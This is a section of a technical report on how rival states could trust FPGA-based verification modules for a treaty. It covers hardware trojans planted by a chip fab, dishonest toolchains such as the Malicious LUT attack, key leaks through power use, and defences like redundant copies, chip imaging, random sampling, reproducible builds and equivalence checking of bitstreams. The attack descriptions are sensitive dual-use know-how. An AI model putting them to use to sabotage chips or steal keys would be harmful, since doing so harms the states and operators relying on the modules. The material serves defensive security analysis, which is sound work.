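The simplest way to ensure that the chips are made before the circuit is designed is to buy them first. Silicon Exposed lists this as one of three conditions for limiting what an attacker can do, along with developing the circuit on a computer with no network connection and using no ready-made design blocks. Two governments could buy a stock of ordinary FPGAs and put them in joint storage before anyone writes the gateware. A fab might still have anticipated parts of the circuit, such as a standard hash function, but it could not have known where on the chip they would be placed.

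Such a stock would have to last as long as the treaty and include spares and modules for data centres that nobody has planned yet. Network links will also get faster, and old chips may not keep up. If someone finds a serious flaw in the stored chip model that a gateware change cannot work around, the parties have no other chips of the same age to replace it with.

Proving the age of the chips is also difficult. A date printed on the package is weak evidence because chips are easy to relabel. The parties would need seals and inventories from the day of purchase, and neither could leave the other alone with the stock. They would also have to start early, because a state that expects a treaty could prepare compromised parts or secretly replace chips at a distributor before the official purchase.

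Random purchases address a different danger, that the fab makes a special sabotaged batch for the treaty buyer. Inspectors could choose chips at random from the stock of many distributors. If the fab had sabotaged 1% of a run of a million chips and the inspectors drew 10,000, they would get about 100 bad ones. To compromise most of the modules, the fab would have to sabotage most of the run, which would expose its trojan to ordinary customers in the way Trimberger describes.

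This exposure deters the fab less once the treaty design is public. The fab can then make the trojan respond only to a pattern that the treaty circuit produces and other designs almost never do. Commercial customers would have no fault to report, and a chip returned for another reason would probably pass its tests. Buying chips at random hides which ones will go into modules, but the fab can still put the same trojan into every chip.

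The parties can also change the placement after delivery. The host and verifier generate a new seed together, run the toolchain again and load the result. Even if the fab had read all the gateware, it could not have known where this version would put the critical logic, so it would have had to guess, as in the worked example. The pins and hard blocks, however, do not move. Changing the placement after delivery makes newly manufactured chips usable, and a treaty will need new chips if it outlasts its first stock.

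Changing the placement repeatedly is not always an improvement. If the parties change it every month for five years, the chance that at least one of the 60 placements puts critical logic on one of the 10 sabotaged sites is about 26%. A verifier may accept this risk because a month of false reports from one module does little damage, but a host may not, because a month is more than enough time to leak a key. Each new placement also produces a new bitstream, and both sides have to check that it still contains the circuit they agreed on. If each of 10,000 modules had its own placement, they would have to check 10,000 bitstreams in every round.

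## Which hardware trojans work without knowing the design, and can they be found?

A fab that cannot predict where the treaty circuit will go can still attack the parts of the chip that every circuit uses. Any design needs a clock, power and pins, and a verification module would also need memory and fast network links. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks in FPGA Devices*, Mal-Sarkar, Krishna and colleagues (2014) presented what they believed to be the first analysis of trojans in FPGA hardware. A longer follow-up by Mal-Sarkar and colleagues sorts these trojans by trigger and payload.

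### Triggers that every design supplies

Some trojans are always on. One might invert every bit of the bitstream as it loads. The first test of the chip would expose that trojan, so a careful attacker adds a trigger.

Mal-Sarkar and colleagues divide triggers that respond to logic values by whether they depend on the loaded design. A design-dependent trigger responds to something in the user's circuit, such as a particular LUT's output or stored bits. A design-independent trigger needs only what the chip provides to every design, so it works even if the fab doesn't know how the chip will be used.

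The simplest design-independent trigger is a counter that adds one at every clock tick and fires when it reaches a set value. At 200 million ticks per second, a 32-bit counter reaches its maximum in about 21 seconds, which a test might catch. A 52-bit counter takes about 260 days, longer than any plausible acceptance test. Regular power cuts are a simple defence, because the counter loses its count when the power goes off unless the fab has also given it permanent memory.

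A hardware trojan could be triggered by wear. *Ingress of threshold voltage triggered hardware trojan* (Aslam, 2020) considers transistors whose switching voltage drifts as the chip ages, and drifts faster in the chip's hotter regions. A trojan that waits for enough drift would be dormant in every new chip that inspectors tested.

### What a treaty module could tolerate

Once triggered, the trojan either makes the chip malfunction or leaks information. How much this matters to a treaty depends on which of the three requirements the module then fails to meet.

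| Trojan | What it threatens | Can a module tolerate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown on a signal | Availability | Yes, unless many modules fail together |
| Degraded clock or power | Availability, sometimes integrity | Mostly, with checks elsewhere on the board |
| Altered configuration cells | Integrity | Yes, if redundant copies disagree |
| Sabotaged hard block | Any of the three | Depends on the block, worst for network links |
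| Weakened random numbers | Confidentiality and integrity | Yes, if each side supplies its own source |
| Leak through power or radio | Confidentiality, and integrity if the signing key leaks | Only with filtering and shielding |

A shutdown signal could be a pattern in network traffic, which reaches the chip's transceivers whatever circuit the chip holds. The verifier would notice a dead module and so would not be misled, but neither side could easily tell who sent the signal. The host may have wanted to stop the monitoring, or a rival may have wanted to make the host look guilty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests handling reliability problems through regular maintenance or through configurations that tolerate partial failure. These measures cover occasional breakdowns, but if one signal disables every module on the same day, spares of the same chip model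 will probably fail too. The agreement would need a rule for what happens next, such as immediate visits by inspectors.

Clocks are an easy target because many FPGAs generate them in a hard block, the clock manager, which keeps its settings in a small memory. In an example from Mal-Sarkar and colleagues, the trojan changes those settings to speed up the clock when a counter runs out. If signals need 4.8 nanoseconds to cross the slowest path in the treaty circuit, the circuit works at 200 megahertz, where the clock ticks every 5 nanoseconds. At 250 megahertz it ticks every 4, so some flip-flops store values that have not settled. The errors appear wherever the slowest paths happen to be, so a fab would struggle to turn them into a believable report of compliance. A second oscillator on the board could reveal the wrong frequency.

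A trojan can cause physical damage by switching on the output driver of a pin that the design uses as an input, so that the FPGA and the chip connected to that pin drive the same wire to opposite voltages. The resulting current may destroy either chip. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues recommend measuring the current with a sensor on the board, since the fab could have tampered with a sensor inside the FPGA.

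A trojan can also alter configuration cells after the configuration is loaded, which changes the contents of LUTs or the routing between them. Most such changes would visibly break the circuit. The dangerous ones resemble the change from 1001 to 1111, which makes the two-bit match check always pass. The chip can read its configuration back and compare checksums, but the same fab made the configuration logic that does this.

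Hard blocks give the fab more control because it knows exactly what they will do. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues describe a trojan in a memory block that shifts the read address by one, so the block returns the neighbouring word. Repeated every clock cycle, this can send the memory's entire contents to an output. Network transceivers are a greater risk because they handle every packet and connect to the outside. A transceiver that changed a few bits before hashing would make an honest host's records fail the verifier's check. In the gateway design, the host could detect this because it recomputes every hash.

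The module uses random numbers to choose which packets to sample and to generate keys. A sabotaged source might have only about 4.3 billion ($2^{32}$) possible starting values, but scramble them so well that the output passes every statistical test. A host that knew the scrambling method could try every starting value on an ordinary computer and predict which packets the module would sample. The gateway combines one random number from each side, which still works if one source is bad, as long as the two sources are not in the same FPGA.

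### Leaks through the power supply

A trojan can leak a secret without changing any of the chip's outputs. It can make the chip's power use rise and fall slightly with the secret's bits, and Mal-Sarkar and colleagues cite a design that spreads each bit over many clock cycles to hide it in the power trace. A trojan could also send the secret by radio or through the module's idle programming port.

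This kind of trojan has been built in silicon. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) describes a 65-nanometre ASIC with four encryption circuits, each containing a trojan that leaked the key through power use. It reports that the attack worked on every sample tested and takes a little over an hour to mount. *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) cites a survey which found that inserting a trojan takes great expertise and resources. The two findings are compatible if most of the difficulty lies in getting access to the layout and the production line, which a state that controls a fab already has. But the ASIC's layout showed where the keys were, and an FPGA's layout would show this only for keys in hard blocks.

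The verifier is more exposed to such a leak than the host. Someone who wants the host's model weights must get a receiver near the module, and the host can shield the room and filter the power lines. The verifier's signing key is in the host's building, where the host can record the module's power use for months. If the host's fab planted the trojan, the host could recover the key and sign false reports. The verifier would therefore want the power filter inside the module's sealed enclosure.

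### Could a trojan recognise a standard function?

A treaty module would use published building blocks such as the SHA-3 hash function, whose regular structure might let a trojan identify them wherever the toolchain puts them. The closest proposals are from Mal-Sarkar and colleagues, who describe design-dependent triggers that respond to particular bits in a lookup table or to neighbouring words in a memory. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a trojan in FPGA silicon that identifies a whole function by its structure.

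The match check shows why the idea is plausible. A six-input LUT can compare three pairs of bits at once by storing a 1 in eight of its 64 cells. Even if the toolchain swaps the inputs, only 15 patterns are possible. A trojan that responded to one of them would almost never fire by accident in another customer's design.

A detector for one 64-bit pattern takes dozens of gates, though, so putting one beside every LUT would noticeably enlarge the chip. Reading fewer cells saves gates but causes more false alarms in ordinary designs. A detector at a single LUT helps only if the match check is placed there, so recognition makes sabotage more selective but doesn't improve the fab's odds of choosing the right site. The exception is a detector in the configuration logic, because the whole bitstream passes through that logic.

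Designers can also disguise the function by inverting one side of the comparison, which changes the pattern stored in the LUT but not the circuit's answer. The toolchain can merge part of the comparison with neighbouring logic, which changes the contents of several LUTs. These changes add little overhead, and both states can confirm that the new version computes the same function.

### Redundant copies and what they cost

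To counter trojans inserted at the fab, Trimberger proposed running three copies of the critical logic and taking a majority vote. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues propose a less demanding scheme that runs two copies and checks them with a comparator. A third copy starts only if the two disagree, to identify which is wrong. They simulated both schemes for a small 32-bit processor on an Altera FPGA.

| Version | Logic elements | Power | Longest delay |
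|---|---|---|---|
| Single processor | 2,082 | 29.0 mW | 18.0 ns |
| Three copies with a vote | 7,221 | 89.7 mW | 19.7 ns |
| Two copies and an idle spare | 7,244 | 48.5 mW | 19.7 ns |

The idle spare saves almost half the power of full triplication, but no space. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues point out that two copies are enough to detect an error and block the output. A treaty module could reasonably use only two. It would then produce no output whenever the copies disagreed, which protects integrity but reduces availability.

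If a trojan responds to certain LUT contents and the fab has put it at the locations of two identical copies, both give the same wrong answer at the same moment and the comparator detects no mismatch. The remedy is to group the logic gates differently in each copy, so that the LUT contents and the wires between LUTs differ. This adds little area. For the processor's arithmetic unit, three different copies took 860 logic elements, compared with 850 for three identical ones. Several units can also share spares, which in one test reduced the area from 3,166 elements to 2,184.

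Protecting smaller pieces separately locates a fault more precisely but takes more area and slows the circuit. Triplicating each component of the arithmetic unit took 8.6 times the area of a single unit and made it 1.6 times slower, while triplicating the whole unit took 3.8 times the area and did not slow it.

The comparator is an obvious target, and Mal-Sarkar and colleagues suggest testing it exhaustively because it is small. Such testing finds permanent faults, but a comparator can pass every test and still contain a trojan that a counter will activate next year. All copies on a chip also share its power supply and configuration logic, and only a second chip, preferably from another vendor, can address that problem.

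### Checking outputs with a secret code

Another approach is to check a circuit's outputs against a code that the fab does not know. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) adds circuits that predict the parity of selected output bits, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. The user loads a random selection after fabrication, because a fab that knew which bits a check covered could flip two of them together and leave the parity unchanged. If the fab does not know the selection, each check has a one in two chance of missing a change, so $r$ independent checks miss it with probability $2^{-r}$. Three checks would catch 87.5% of changes and eight would catch 99.6%.

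Those two figures are also the ends of the range that Wu and colleagues report for attacks on a general processor made without detailed knowledge of the design. The protection added 114% to 165% to the processor's area and 34% to 61% to its power use, with almost no loss of speed. The overhead can be much lower for specialised circuits, where they report detecting 99.998% of such attacks with as little as 7.4% extra area. Hashing is also a specialised job, so a treaty module's overhead might be closer to the low end, but nobody has measured it.

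The alarm needs protection too, because a trojan could hold a single alarm wire at "no error". Wu and colleagues have the checkers send a constantly changing sequence that a separate monitor can predict, and any other value counts as an alarm. They don't address leaks through power or radio, because such leaks never change the outputs.

### Swapping circuits while the chip runs

*Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (Alanwar, Aboelnaga and colleagues, 2016) uses partial reconfiguration to defend against malicious design blocks from outside suppliers. The system runs three suppliers' versions of the same block and compares checksums of their outputs. It replaces any version that errs too often and rotates the others on a schedule. Replacing one block takes about 8% of the time needed to program the whole FPGA.

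Rotation is less effective against a fab. It puts different logic on a sabotaged site, so a trojan that needs a particular circuit loses its target at the next swap. But the sabotage stays in the silicon, and a trojan in the clock manager is unaffected. Like repeated changes of placement, frequent rotation also makes it more likely that a critical LUT will at some point occupy a sabotaged site.

### Testing a blank chip

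Testers can load circuits made only for testing and erase them afterwards, so a thorough test takes no space in the final design. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues propose filling small clusters of LUTs with random configurations, feeding them inputs and using other parts of the chip to compare the results. Testers would then repeat this with larger clusters.

Testing with random configurations works well for simple triggers. If a trojan fires when four particular configuration cells hold certain values, each random configuration has a 1 in 16 chance of setting it off. After 100 random configurations, the chance that it has never fired is about 0.16%. A trigger that reads 64 cells would fire on average once in $2^{64}$ random configurations, more than any test could run. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues therefore assume triggers of two to four nearby inputs. A fab's only reason to stay within that limit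 is that larger triggers take more gates and are easier to see.

Power measurements can find some trojans before they activate. If testers keep the clock running and hold all inputs constant, the loaded circuit stops switching, but a hidden counter keeps switching and draws current. However, current draw normally varies between chips, and this variation can hide a small counter. Wu and colleagues note that such methods also tend to raise false alarms, which would be a problem between states that already distrust each other.

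### Doing without hard blocks

Designers can avoid using hard blocks for critical logic by building its memories and multipliers out of LUTs. This removes the fab's most predictable targets, but the design grows quickly. Each LUT stores 64 bits, so a 36,864-bit memory needs at least 576 LUTs.

This is impractical for the traffic gateway. Its table takes about 200 bytes per connection, so 100,000 simultaneous connections need 20 megabytes. Storing that in LUTs would take 2.5 million of them, about five times as many as the $4,000 FPGA that Cankaya and colleagues considered for hashing has. A hashing circuit on its own needs far less memory and could probably work without hard memory blocks, but it would still need transceivers, because ordinary programmable logic is too slow for the signals on a fast network link. The transceivers could be on a separate chip, but the parties would then have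 to trust that chip's fab instead.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

A laboratory can also look for sabotage directly. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) lists three ways a fab can alter a layout: adding circuitry, removing it, or replacing existing logic with its own. A good image of the chip should reveal all three if the laboratory has a reliable reference to compare it with.

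Trojans should be easier to find on an FPGA because its fabric consists of thousands of copies of the same tile, a block of LUTs with its wiring. If the fab has changed a few tiles, they should differ from the rest, and inspectors can find them without a layout from the vendor. If it has changed every tile in the same way, the tiles will all match, but a team can study one tile in full detail and work out what each transistor does. This would also reveal a trojan that the vendor had put in the design, which a comparison with the vendor's layout would miss.

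Hard blocks interrupt the chip's repeating pattern. There may be hundreds of memory blocks, but only a few clock managers or processors and one set of configuration logic. Inspectors cannot check a unique block against identical neighbours, so they must either obtain the vendor's layout or reverse-engineer a large irregular circuit. The parts that a fab can attack without knowing the design are therefore often the hardest to check by comparing repeated copies.

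### How well imaging works

In 2016, Mal-Sarkar and colleagues doubted that imaging was a workable defence because it was slow and expensive, layers of metal wiring blocked the view, and each new generation of chips had smaller features. Researchers have since made progress by imaging chips from the back. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues published electron-microscope images of four digital chips made in 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes, along with the chips' layouts. A few cells on each chip differed from the layout to stand in for trojans. The detection software missed altered cells only on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced most of the false alarms.

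Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-analysed the images to find out whether the cause was blurry pictures or the chips themselves. Designers build most digital logic from standard cells, ready-made layouts for small functions such as an inverter. Seen from the back of the chip, each cell shows a pattern of bright dots where vertical metal connections meet the transistors. Dorschel and colleagues combined up to 50 images of each cell type to remove noise, then compared cells of equal width that perform different functions. They scored each pair by the share of dots that match, so two cells with 16 dots in total, 12 of which match, score 0.75.

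The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs of 28-nanometre cells had identical patterns, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres. Most of the very similar pairs had opposite functions, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Sharper images would not help tell apart cells whose dots are in the same places.

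Another common pair is XNOR, which outputs 1 when two bits match, and XOR, which outputs 1 when they differ. XNOR is the fixed form of the 1001 match check. In an ASIC, a fab could reverse the check by replacing the XNOR cell with an XOR cell, and inspectors might see no difference. Dorschel and colleagues modified the layout of a small processor called Ibex in a similar way. Three swaps at 65 nanometres, or two at 28, made it treat all software as having the highest privileges. They simulated these chips but did not manufacture them.

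A swap like this has no trigger, so testing an FPGA would often reveal it. An inverted signal in a LUT would corrupt every design that used the LUT, and the first self-test would detect it. A swap in a hard block's rarely used security check could go undetected for longer. A trojan that stayed dormant would need a trigger and many more altered cells, so inspectors would have more to find.

The chip's designer can remedy this with little overhead. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28-nanometre processor without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, which increased its area by 0.013%, its power use by 0.022% and its delay by 0.047%. The fab could still use the excluded cells, but they would no longer look like any cell in the design. The team's improved software also found all the altered cells in the original 2023 test. Treaty parties who buy FPGAs off the shelf cannot choose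 the cells, although they could ask a vendor to make this change in a future model.

These tests do not cover some other kinds of sabotage. For example, a fab can change a transistor's doping, the impurities that determine how it conducts, without moving any dot. Electron microscopes can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect this to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. Their four chips were also not FPGAs, and no comparable public study of a commercial FPGA appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

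### Inspection without destroying the chip

Reaching the transistors for electron-microscope inspection usually destroys the chip. Less destructive methods all have serious limits. X-ray imaging at this scale has so far needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Infrared imaging gives less detail. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) analyses maps of the magnetic field above a chip, but its test trojans were gateware loaded into an FPGA as a substitute for changes to the silicon.

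Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues review other recent methods from an FPGA buyer's point of view. One uses a laser to read the state of individual transistors while the supply voltage varies. It can find trojans that have never been triggered, but the laboratory has to take the chip off its board and often open the package. Another monitors temperature sensors on the FPGA for unusual behaviour, but its baseline comes from the same chip, so it may miss a trojan that was there from the start.

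They conclude that none of these methods is feasible for ordinary buyers, who have to trust the vendor. Two governments have more money and better laboratories, and can demand more from a vendor. They could afford laser inspection of a few hundred chips, though probably not of every module in a large programme.

### How many chips to examine

Most inspection will therefore rely on samples. As with the gateway's random challenges, if a fraction $f$ of the chips is sabotaged and inspectors examine $n$ chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one bad chip is

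$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of chips are sabotaged, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $4,000 per chip, the sample would cost $1.2 million, excluding laboratory time.

| Share of chips sabotaged | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A fab that uses one set of masks for all its chips will usually put the same trojan in every chip, so it is enough to inspect one. To sabotage only some chips, the fab may need a second set of masks. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* argues that a fab would pay for a second set if the target were valuable enough, as with bank cards or military equipment. The fab would not have to track which chips it had altered, because the same trigger could activate all the trojans.

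Sampling works better for the verifier, which can tolerate a few bad modules, than for a host that fears the theft of its model. If all 300 sampled chips pass, the verifier can be fairly confident that under 1% of the modules are bad. But if one chip in 10,000 is sabotaged, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including a sabotaged one.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the 95% chance falls to about 78%. If the sabotage does not show up in the images, as with two identical cells or a change in doping, examining more chips does not help.

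Examining a chip destroys it, so neither rival can repeat the other's examination. Each side would therefore want to draw its own chips from the joint stock and image them in its own laboratory. If one side reports a trojan, the other can examine more chips from the same batch. But if the fab altered only a few, the second side may find nothing and suspect that the first invented the report.

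## How can rival states check that a bitstream is the circuit they agreed on?

Each rival state can keep an exact copy of a bitstream and study it as often as it likes, whereas two states cannot both examine the same chip if the examination destroys it. But bitstreams are hard to interpret because vendors rarely publish what each bit does. Reviewers can read the gateware line by line and could still miss a circuit that the toolchain added when compiling it into a bitstream.

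### What a dishonest tool could change

Each step of the toolchain offers a different opportunity for sabotage.

| Step | What a dishonest tool could do | How the other side could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Add logic or change what a LUT stores | Compare the resulting list of logic elements with the gateware |
| Placement | Put critical LUTs on sites that the fab has sabotaged | Repeat the run with the agreed seed |
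| Routing | Connect a secret signal to an output pin, or send a signal the long way round | Repeat the run, or trace the wires and calculate the delays |
| Bitstream generation | Write bits that do not match the finished design | Recover the circuit from the bitstream |

Bitstream generation is the hardest step to check because every earlier file can be correct even when the bitstream is wrong. For the two-bit match check, the synthesised, placed and routed versions of the design could all contain the right string, 1001, while the program that writes the bitstream stores 1111. The check would then always pass. Engineers usually simulate and test the earlier files, so they would see nothing wrong.

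*Malicious LUT* (Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch, 2016) demonstrated an attack of this kind. A compromised toolchain inserted a trojan that left the design formally equivalent to its source through synthesis, placement and routing. The trojan became active when the tool wrote the bitstream and then stayed on, with no need for a rare input to trigger it. According to *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), the demonstration gave an attacker extra privileges and used the open-source tools for Lattice's iCE40 chips. Wolf had co-written some of those tools. Publishing a tool's source code does not stop someone from altering a copy.

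### Why the vendor's software matters

For most recent FPGAs, only the vendor's software can write a complete bitstream, so a verifier has to trust that software as well as the chip. Loading the circuit after fabrication does not remove the need to trust the software, because once the treaty circuit is public, the vendor can release a new version of its tools with a change that affects only that circuit.

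The vendor's error checks offer little protection. Maló (2026) notes in *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6* that Xilinx's rule checker cannot detect a LUT with the wrong contents, because it looks for illegal designs, such as a wire that leads nowhere, and a LUT that stores 1111 is legal.

The journalist Moyer covered the Malicious LUT attack for EEJournal (2017). Corbett reports for Engineers Australia that Moyer thought only a formal comparison of the final design with the bitstream could catch the attack. Moyer also thought only the FPGA's maker could build a tool to do this, because the bitstream formats were unpublished, and he suggested that vendors publish them. However, researchers have worked out several formats without the vendors' help.

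### Building the bitstream twice

A simpler check uses a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file, so no one needs to understand the bitstream. The host and the verifier would agree on the gateware, tool versions, settings and placement seed. Each would then run the toolchain on its own computers, hash the resulting bitstream and compare the hash with the other's. If the hashes differ, they can compare intermediate files to find the first step where the results diverge.

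This works only if the output does not depend on things like the date or the order in which parallel tasks finish. Baker and colleagues warn that chip-design programs may give different results when re-run, and that the work can be expensive, citing 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design. Building a bitstream for an existing FPGA is a much smaller job. The slowest of Maló's test designs took about 11 minutes with tools that run in a web browser. At 10 minutes per build, 100 ordinary computers could produce 10,000 different placements in about 17 hours. A treaty circuit would probably be larger and take longer, but the computing would still cost very little compared with a data centre.

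Matching hashes show that neither side tampered with its own copy of the tools. But if both sides use the same corrupted program, both get the same corrupted bitstream. With open-source tools, each side can review the code and compile it. Even then, as Baker and colleagues point out, a corrupted compiler can add malicious code to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in their source. The two sides should therefore compile the tools with different compilers. The resulting binaries will differ, but should still produce the same bitstream.

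### Open tools and documented formats

Researchers usually work out an undocumented bitstream format by having the vendor's tool write bitstreams for designs that differ in one setting, then seeing which bits change. Ender, Swierczynski and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into the Mind of a Trojan Designer*, did this for a Xilinx Spartan-6, which has about 5.5 million possible connections between wires. Testing them one at a time would have taken more than a year, but the chip repeats the same block of switches across its surface, so they mapped one block in full and then needed only one bitstream to locate each of the others. That took 21.5 hours, or 2.6 hours with eight processes in parallel. They could then recover all the wiring of an encryption circuit from its bitstream, except the network that distributes the clock.

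Once a format is known, programmers can write open tools for it. Yosys does synthesis, and nextpnr does placement and routing. *Yosys+nextpnr* (Shah, Hung and colleagues, 2019) reported that the two tools together supported two families from the American vendor Lattice, iCE40 (up to about 8,000 logic elements) and ECP5 (up to 85,000). The paper's test designs included a processor that can boot Linux. Project IceStorm documents the iCE40 format, Project Trellis the ECP5 format, and Project X-Ray the format of Xilinx's 7-series. Project Apicula documents some chips from Gowin, one of the Chinese vendors.

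Maló has added four Spartan-3E chips and two Spartan-6 chips. Documenting the Spartan-3E format took about 7,000 runs of Xilinx's tool, at about a minute each. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, wrote the software under his direction. If one researcher with an AI assistant can document a chip family, a secret format is not much of an obstacle for a government, at least on older chips.

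These open tools do not necessarily produce worse circuits. Across 45 designs, Maló's used 15% to 21% fewer slices (small groups of LUTs and flip-flops) than Xilinx's own tool, which has not changed since 2013. Depending on the settings, the slowest path ranged from 14% shorter to 12% longer.

Maló also found a way to check bitstream generation, the step that the Malicious LUT attack exploits. Two complete toolchains usually produce different bitstreams because they place and route the circuit differently. But when he gave Xilinx's bitstream writer and his own the same placed and routed design, the two files were byte-for-byte identical. The host and the verifier could therefore use separately written programs for this step and compare hashes. If one program secretly changed a LUT, the hashes would not match.

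The main limitation is which chips the open tools cover. The worst-case traffic gateway needs 66,000 six-input LUTs for hashing alone. ECP5 LUTs have only four inputs, so even the largest ECP5 would probably be too small. The 7-series includes larger chips, but it dates from the early 2010s, and newer FPGAs have faster network links. Documentation of hard blocks is also often incomplete. Maló, for example, has not yet covered every clock setting on the Spartan-6. Two governments buying thousands of FPGAs could require the vendor to disclose the bitstream format as a condition of purchase, and then test what the vendor gave them.

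### Two bitstreams with the same circuit

Suppose a module should approve a record only if its hash matches and no alarm is active. A two-input LUT can make this decision.

| Match | Alarm | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the match signal goes to the LUT's first input and the alarm to its second, the LUT must store 0010. A different run of the router may swap the two wires to shorten a path, and the toolchain must then store 0100. Because both the LUT contents and the routing bits have changed, the two bitstreams have completely different hashes, but the circuit does the same thing.

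If a tool swaps the wires but leaves 0010 in the LUT, the module will approve a record only when the hash does not match and an alarm is active. The swapped wiring is legal and would work if the stored bits were reordered to match, and 0010 is correct for the original wiring. A checker therefore has to trace the wires and read the stored bits together to find the problem.

Equivalence checking does this for a whole design. A program first recovers the netlist, the list of logic elements and connections, from the bitstream. It then pairs each flip-flop in the netlist with its counterpart in the agreed gateware. At every tick of the clock, the logic in front of a flip-flop computes the bit that it will store next. If $f$ is that logic in the gateware and $g$ is the version from the bitstream, the checker looks for an input $x$ with

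$$f(x)\oplus g(x)=1$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when two bits differ. With 64 inputs there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ combinations, too many to try, but software called a solver can often prove that no such $x$ exists. If the two circuits start in the same state, and all the flip-flops and outputs pass this check, they will behave identically at every tick. If a check fails, the solver provides an input that shows the difference.

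A solver can run for a very long time on some circuits, particularly multipliers. Proof-carrying hardware shifts much of this work to whoever builds the bitstream, who also supplies a proof that it meets the specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the checking program can be small enough for each state to write its own. Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner (2021) report in *Malicious Routing* that a check of this kind, applied to the bitstream itself, detected the Malicious LUT attack.

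### Luna's bitstream analysis

Luna Innovations, an American company, had described a similar tool several years before Moyer wrote that only vendors could build one. In *The Integrity of FPGA Designs*, its employees Graf, Harper and Lerner (2012) present software that converts a bitstream into a netlist and compares it with the source. The software combines structural comparison, simulation and formal proof, and lists every feature that does not match. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, partly funded the work.

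Graf and colleagues require that the bitstream contain the function in a description the user trusts, and nothing else. Ordinary testing mainly checks that the function is there. Treaty inspectors also need to check that nothing has been added, because a circuit that hashes every packet correctly could still have an extra part that leaks the signing key.

They claim that the software gives a mathematical guarantee, but they sell the technology, and their paper includes no test results or list of supported chips. China would be unlikely to rely on a checker that the US military paid for, but it wouldn't have to, because each state can run its own checker on the same bitstream.

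### What an equivalence check leaves unproved

If the agreed gateware contains a trojan, a bitstream with the same trojan will pass an equivalence check. Human reviewers have to find the trojan in the source, although software can suggest where to look. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for LUTs whose output almost never changes, which is usually true of a trojan's trigger. In one encryption circuit, the trigger responded to only one of $2^{128}$ inputs, and adding the trojan created 17 LUTs whose outputs changed extremely rarely. Hu and colleagues say that the method also works on circuits recovered from bitstreams. It would raise some false alarms on a treaty module, because the module's own hash comparator almost never reports a match when tested with random data.

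A trojan can also hide in cases that the specification does not cover. If the gateware does not define what happens when a packet has an unused type number, a tool can implement any behaviour for that case without contradicting the source. The two sides can prevent this by defining an output for every input.

Trojans triggered by a supposedly impossible combination of signals are harder to rule out. If two wires can never both carry a 1 in normal operation, extra logic that activates only when they do leaves the circuit's normal behaviour unchanged, so it can pass an equivalence check. Hu and colleagues describe earlier research in which running the clock too fast produced such a combination. A dishonest toolchain could therefore insert the trojan and a sabotaged clock manager could trigger it, even though each looks harmless alone. The defence is to require an explanation for every LUT in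 the bitstream, including those that appear to do nothing.

Equivalence checking also doesn't cover timing or power use. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) describes FPGA trojans that only lengthen the paths of existing signals, which can be done without adding logic. A reproducible build would expose such a change if only one side's tools had made it. If both sides used the same corrupted router, they would have to calculate the delays themselves from the recovered wiring. Maló's timing estimates were within 1.4% of Xilinx's on average, so an independent calculation is possible on some chips.

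The recovered netlist is also only as reliable as the documentation of the format. Researchers learn what the bits mean from the vendor's tool, so they may never see a setting that the tool does not normally use. Maló's software will not write a bitstream that needs a feature he has not measured. A treaty checker could reject any file that contains a bit whose meaning is undocumented.

Finally, someone could change the file after the check. Ahmed and colleagues built a trojan that is disconnected from the rest of the circuit in the bitstream and gets connected only while the FPGA is being programmed. They say existing bitstream checks cannot stop this attack. A stricter check could reject disconnected logic, and the two sides could hash the file again at the module's input. They would still depend on the chip to load the file it was given.

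### Is the toolchain a bigger risk than the fab?

An anonymous industry source interviewed by Kidd and colleagues thought it was easier to inject code into gateware than to get into TSMC. This is only one opinion, but there are good reasons to believe it. Someone who attacks the software needs access to a computer rather than a production line, can study the finished circuit, and can try again after a failure. Kidd and colleagues also warn that chip designers often lack full control over their cloud-based design software. Microchip, which makes FPGAs for defence customers, confirmed in 2024 that an intruder had gained access to its server. A treaty build should therefore run on each side's own computers, with no network connection.

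A bitstream is easier to attack than a circuit fixed in silicon, but the gap is smaller for a treaty, because a state with a fab under its jurisdiction does not have to break in. Sabotage at the fab is also harder to find, because inspectors can image only a sample of the chips, whereas both sides can check the bitstream for every module if they can read its format. An older FPGA with a documented format may therefore be a better choice than a faster one with a secret format for jobs it can handle, such as hashing traffic on a slower link.

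## Can the silicon that loads and guards the bitstream be trusted?

Even if two states agree on every bit of a bitstream, they still depend on the FPGA's configuration logic to load it. That logic is fixed in silicon and identical in every chip of a model, so a fab can prepare an attack on it years before anyone writes the treaty circuit.

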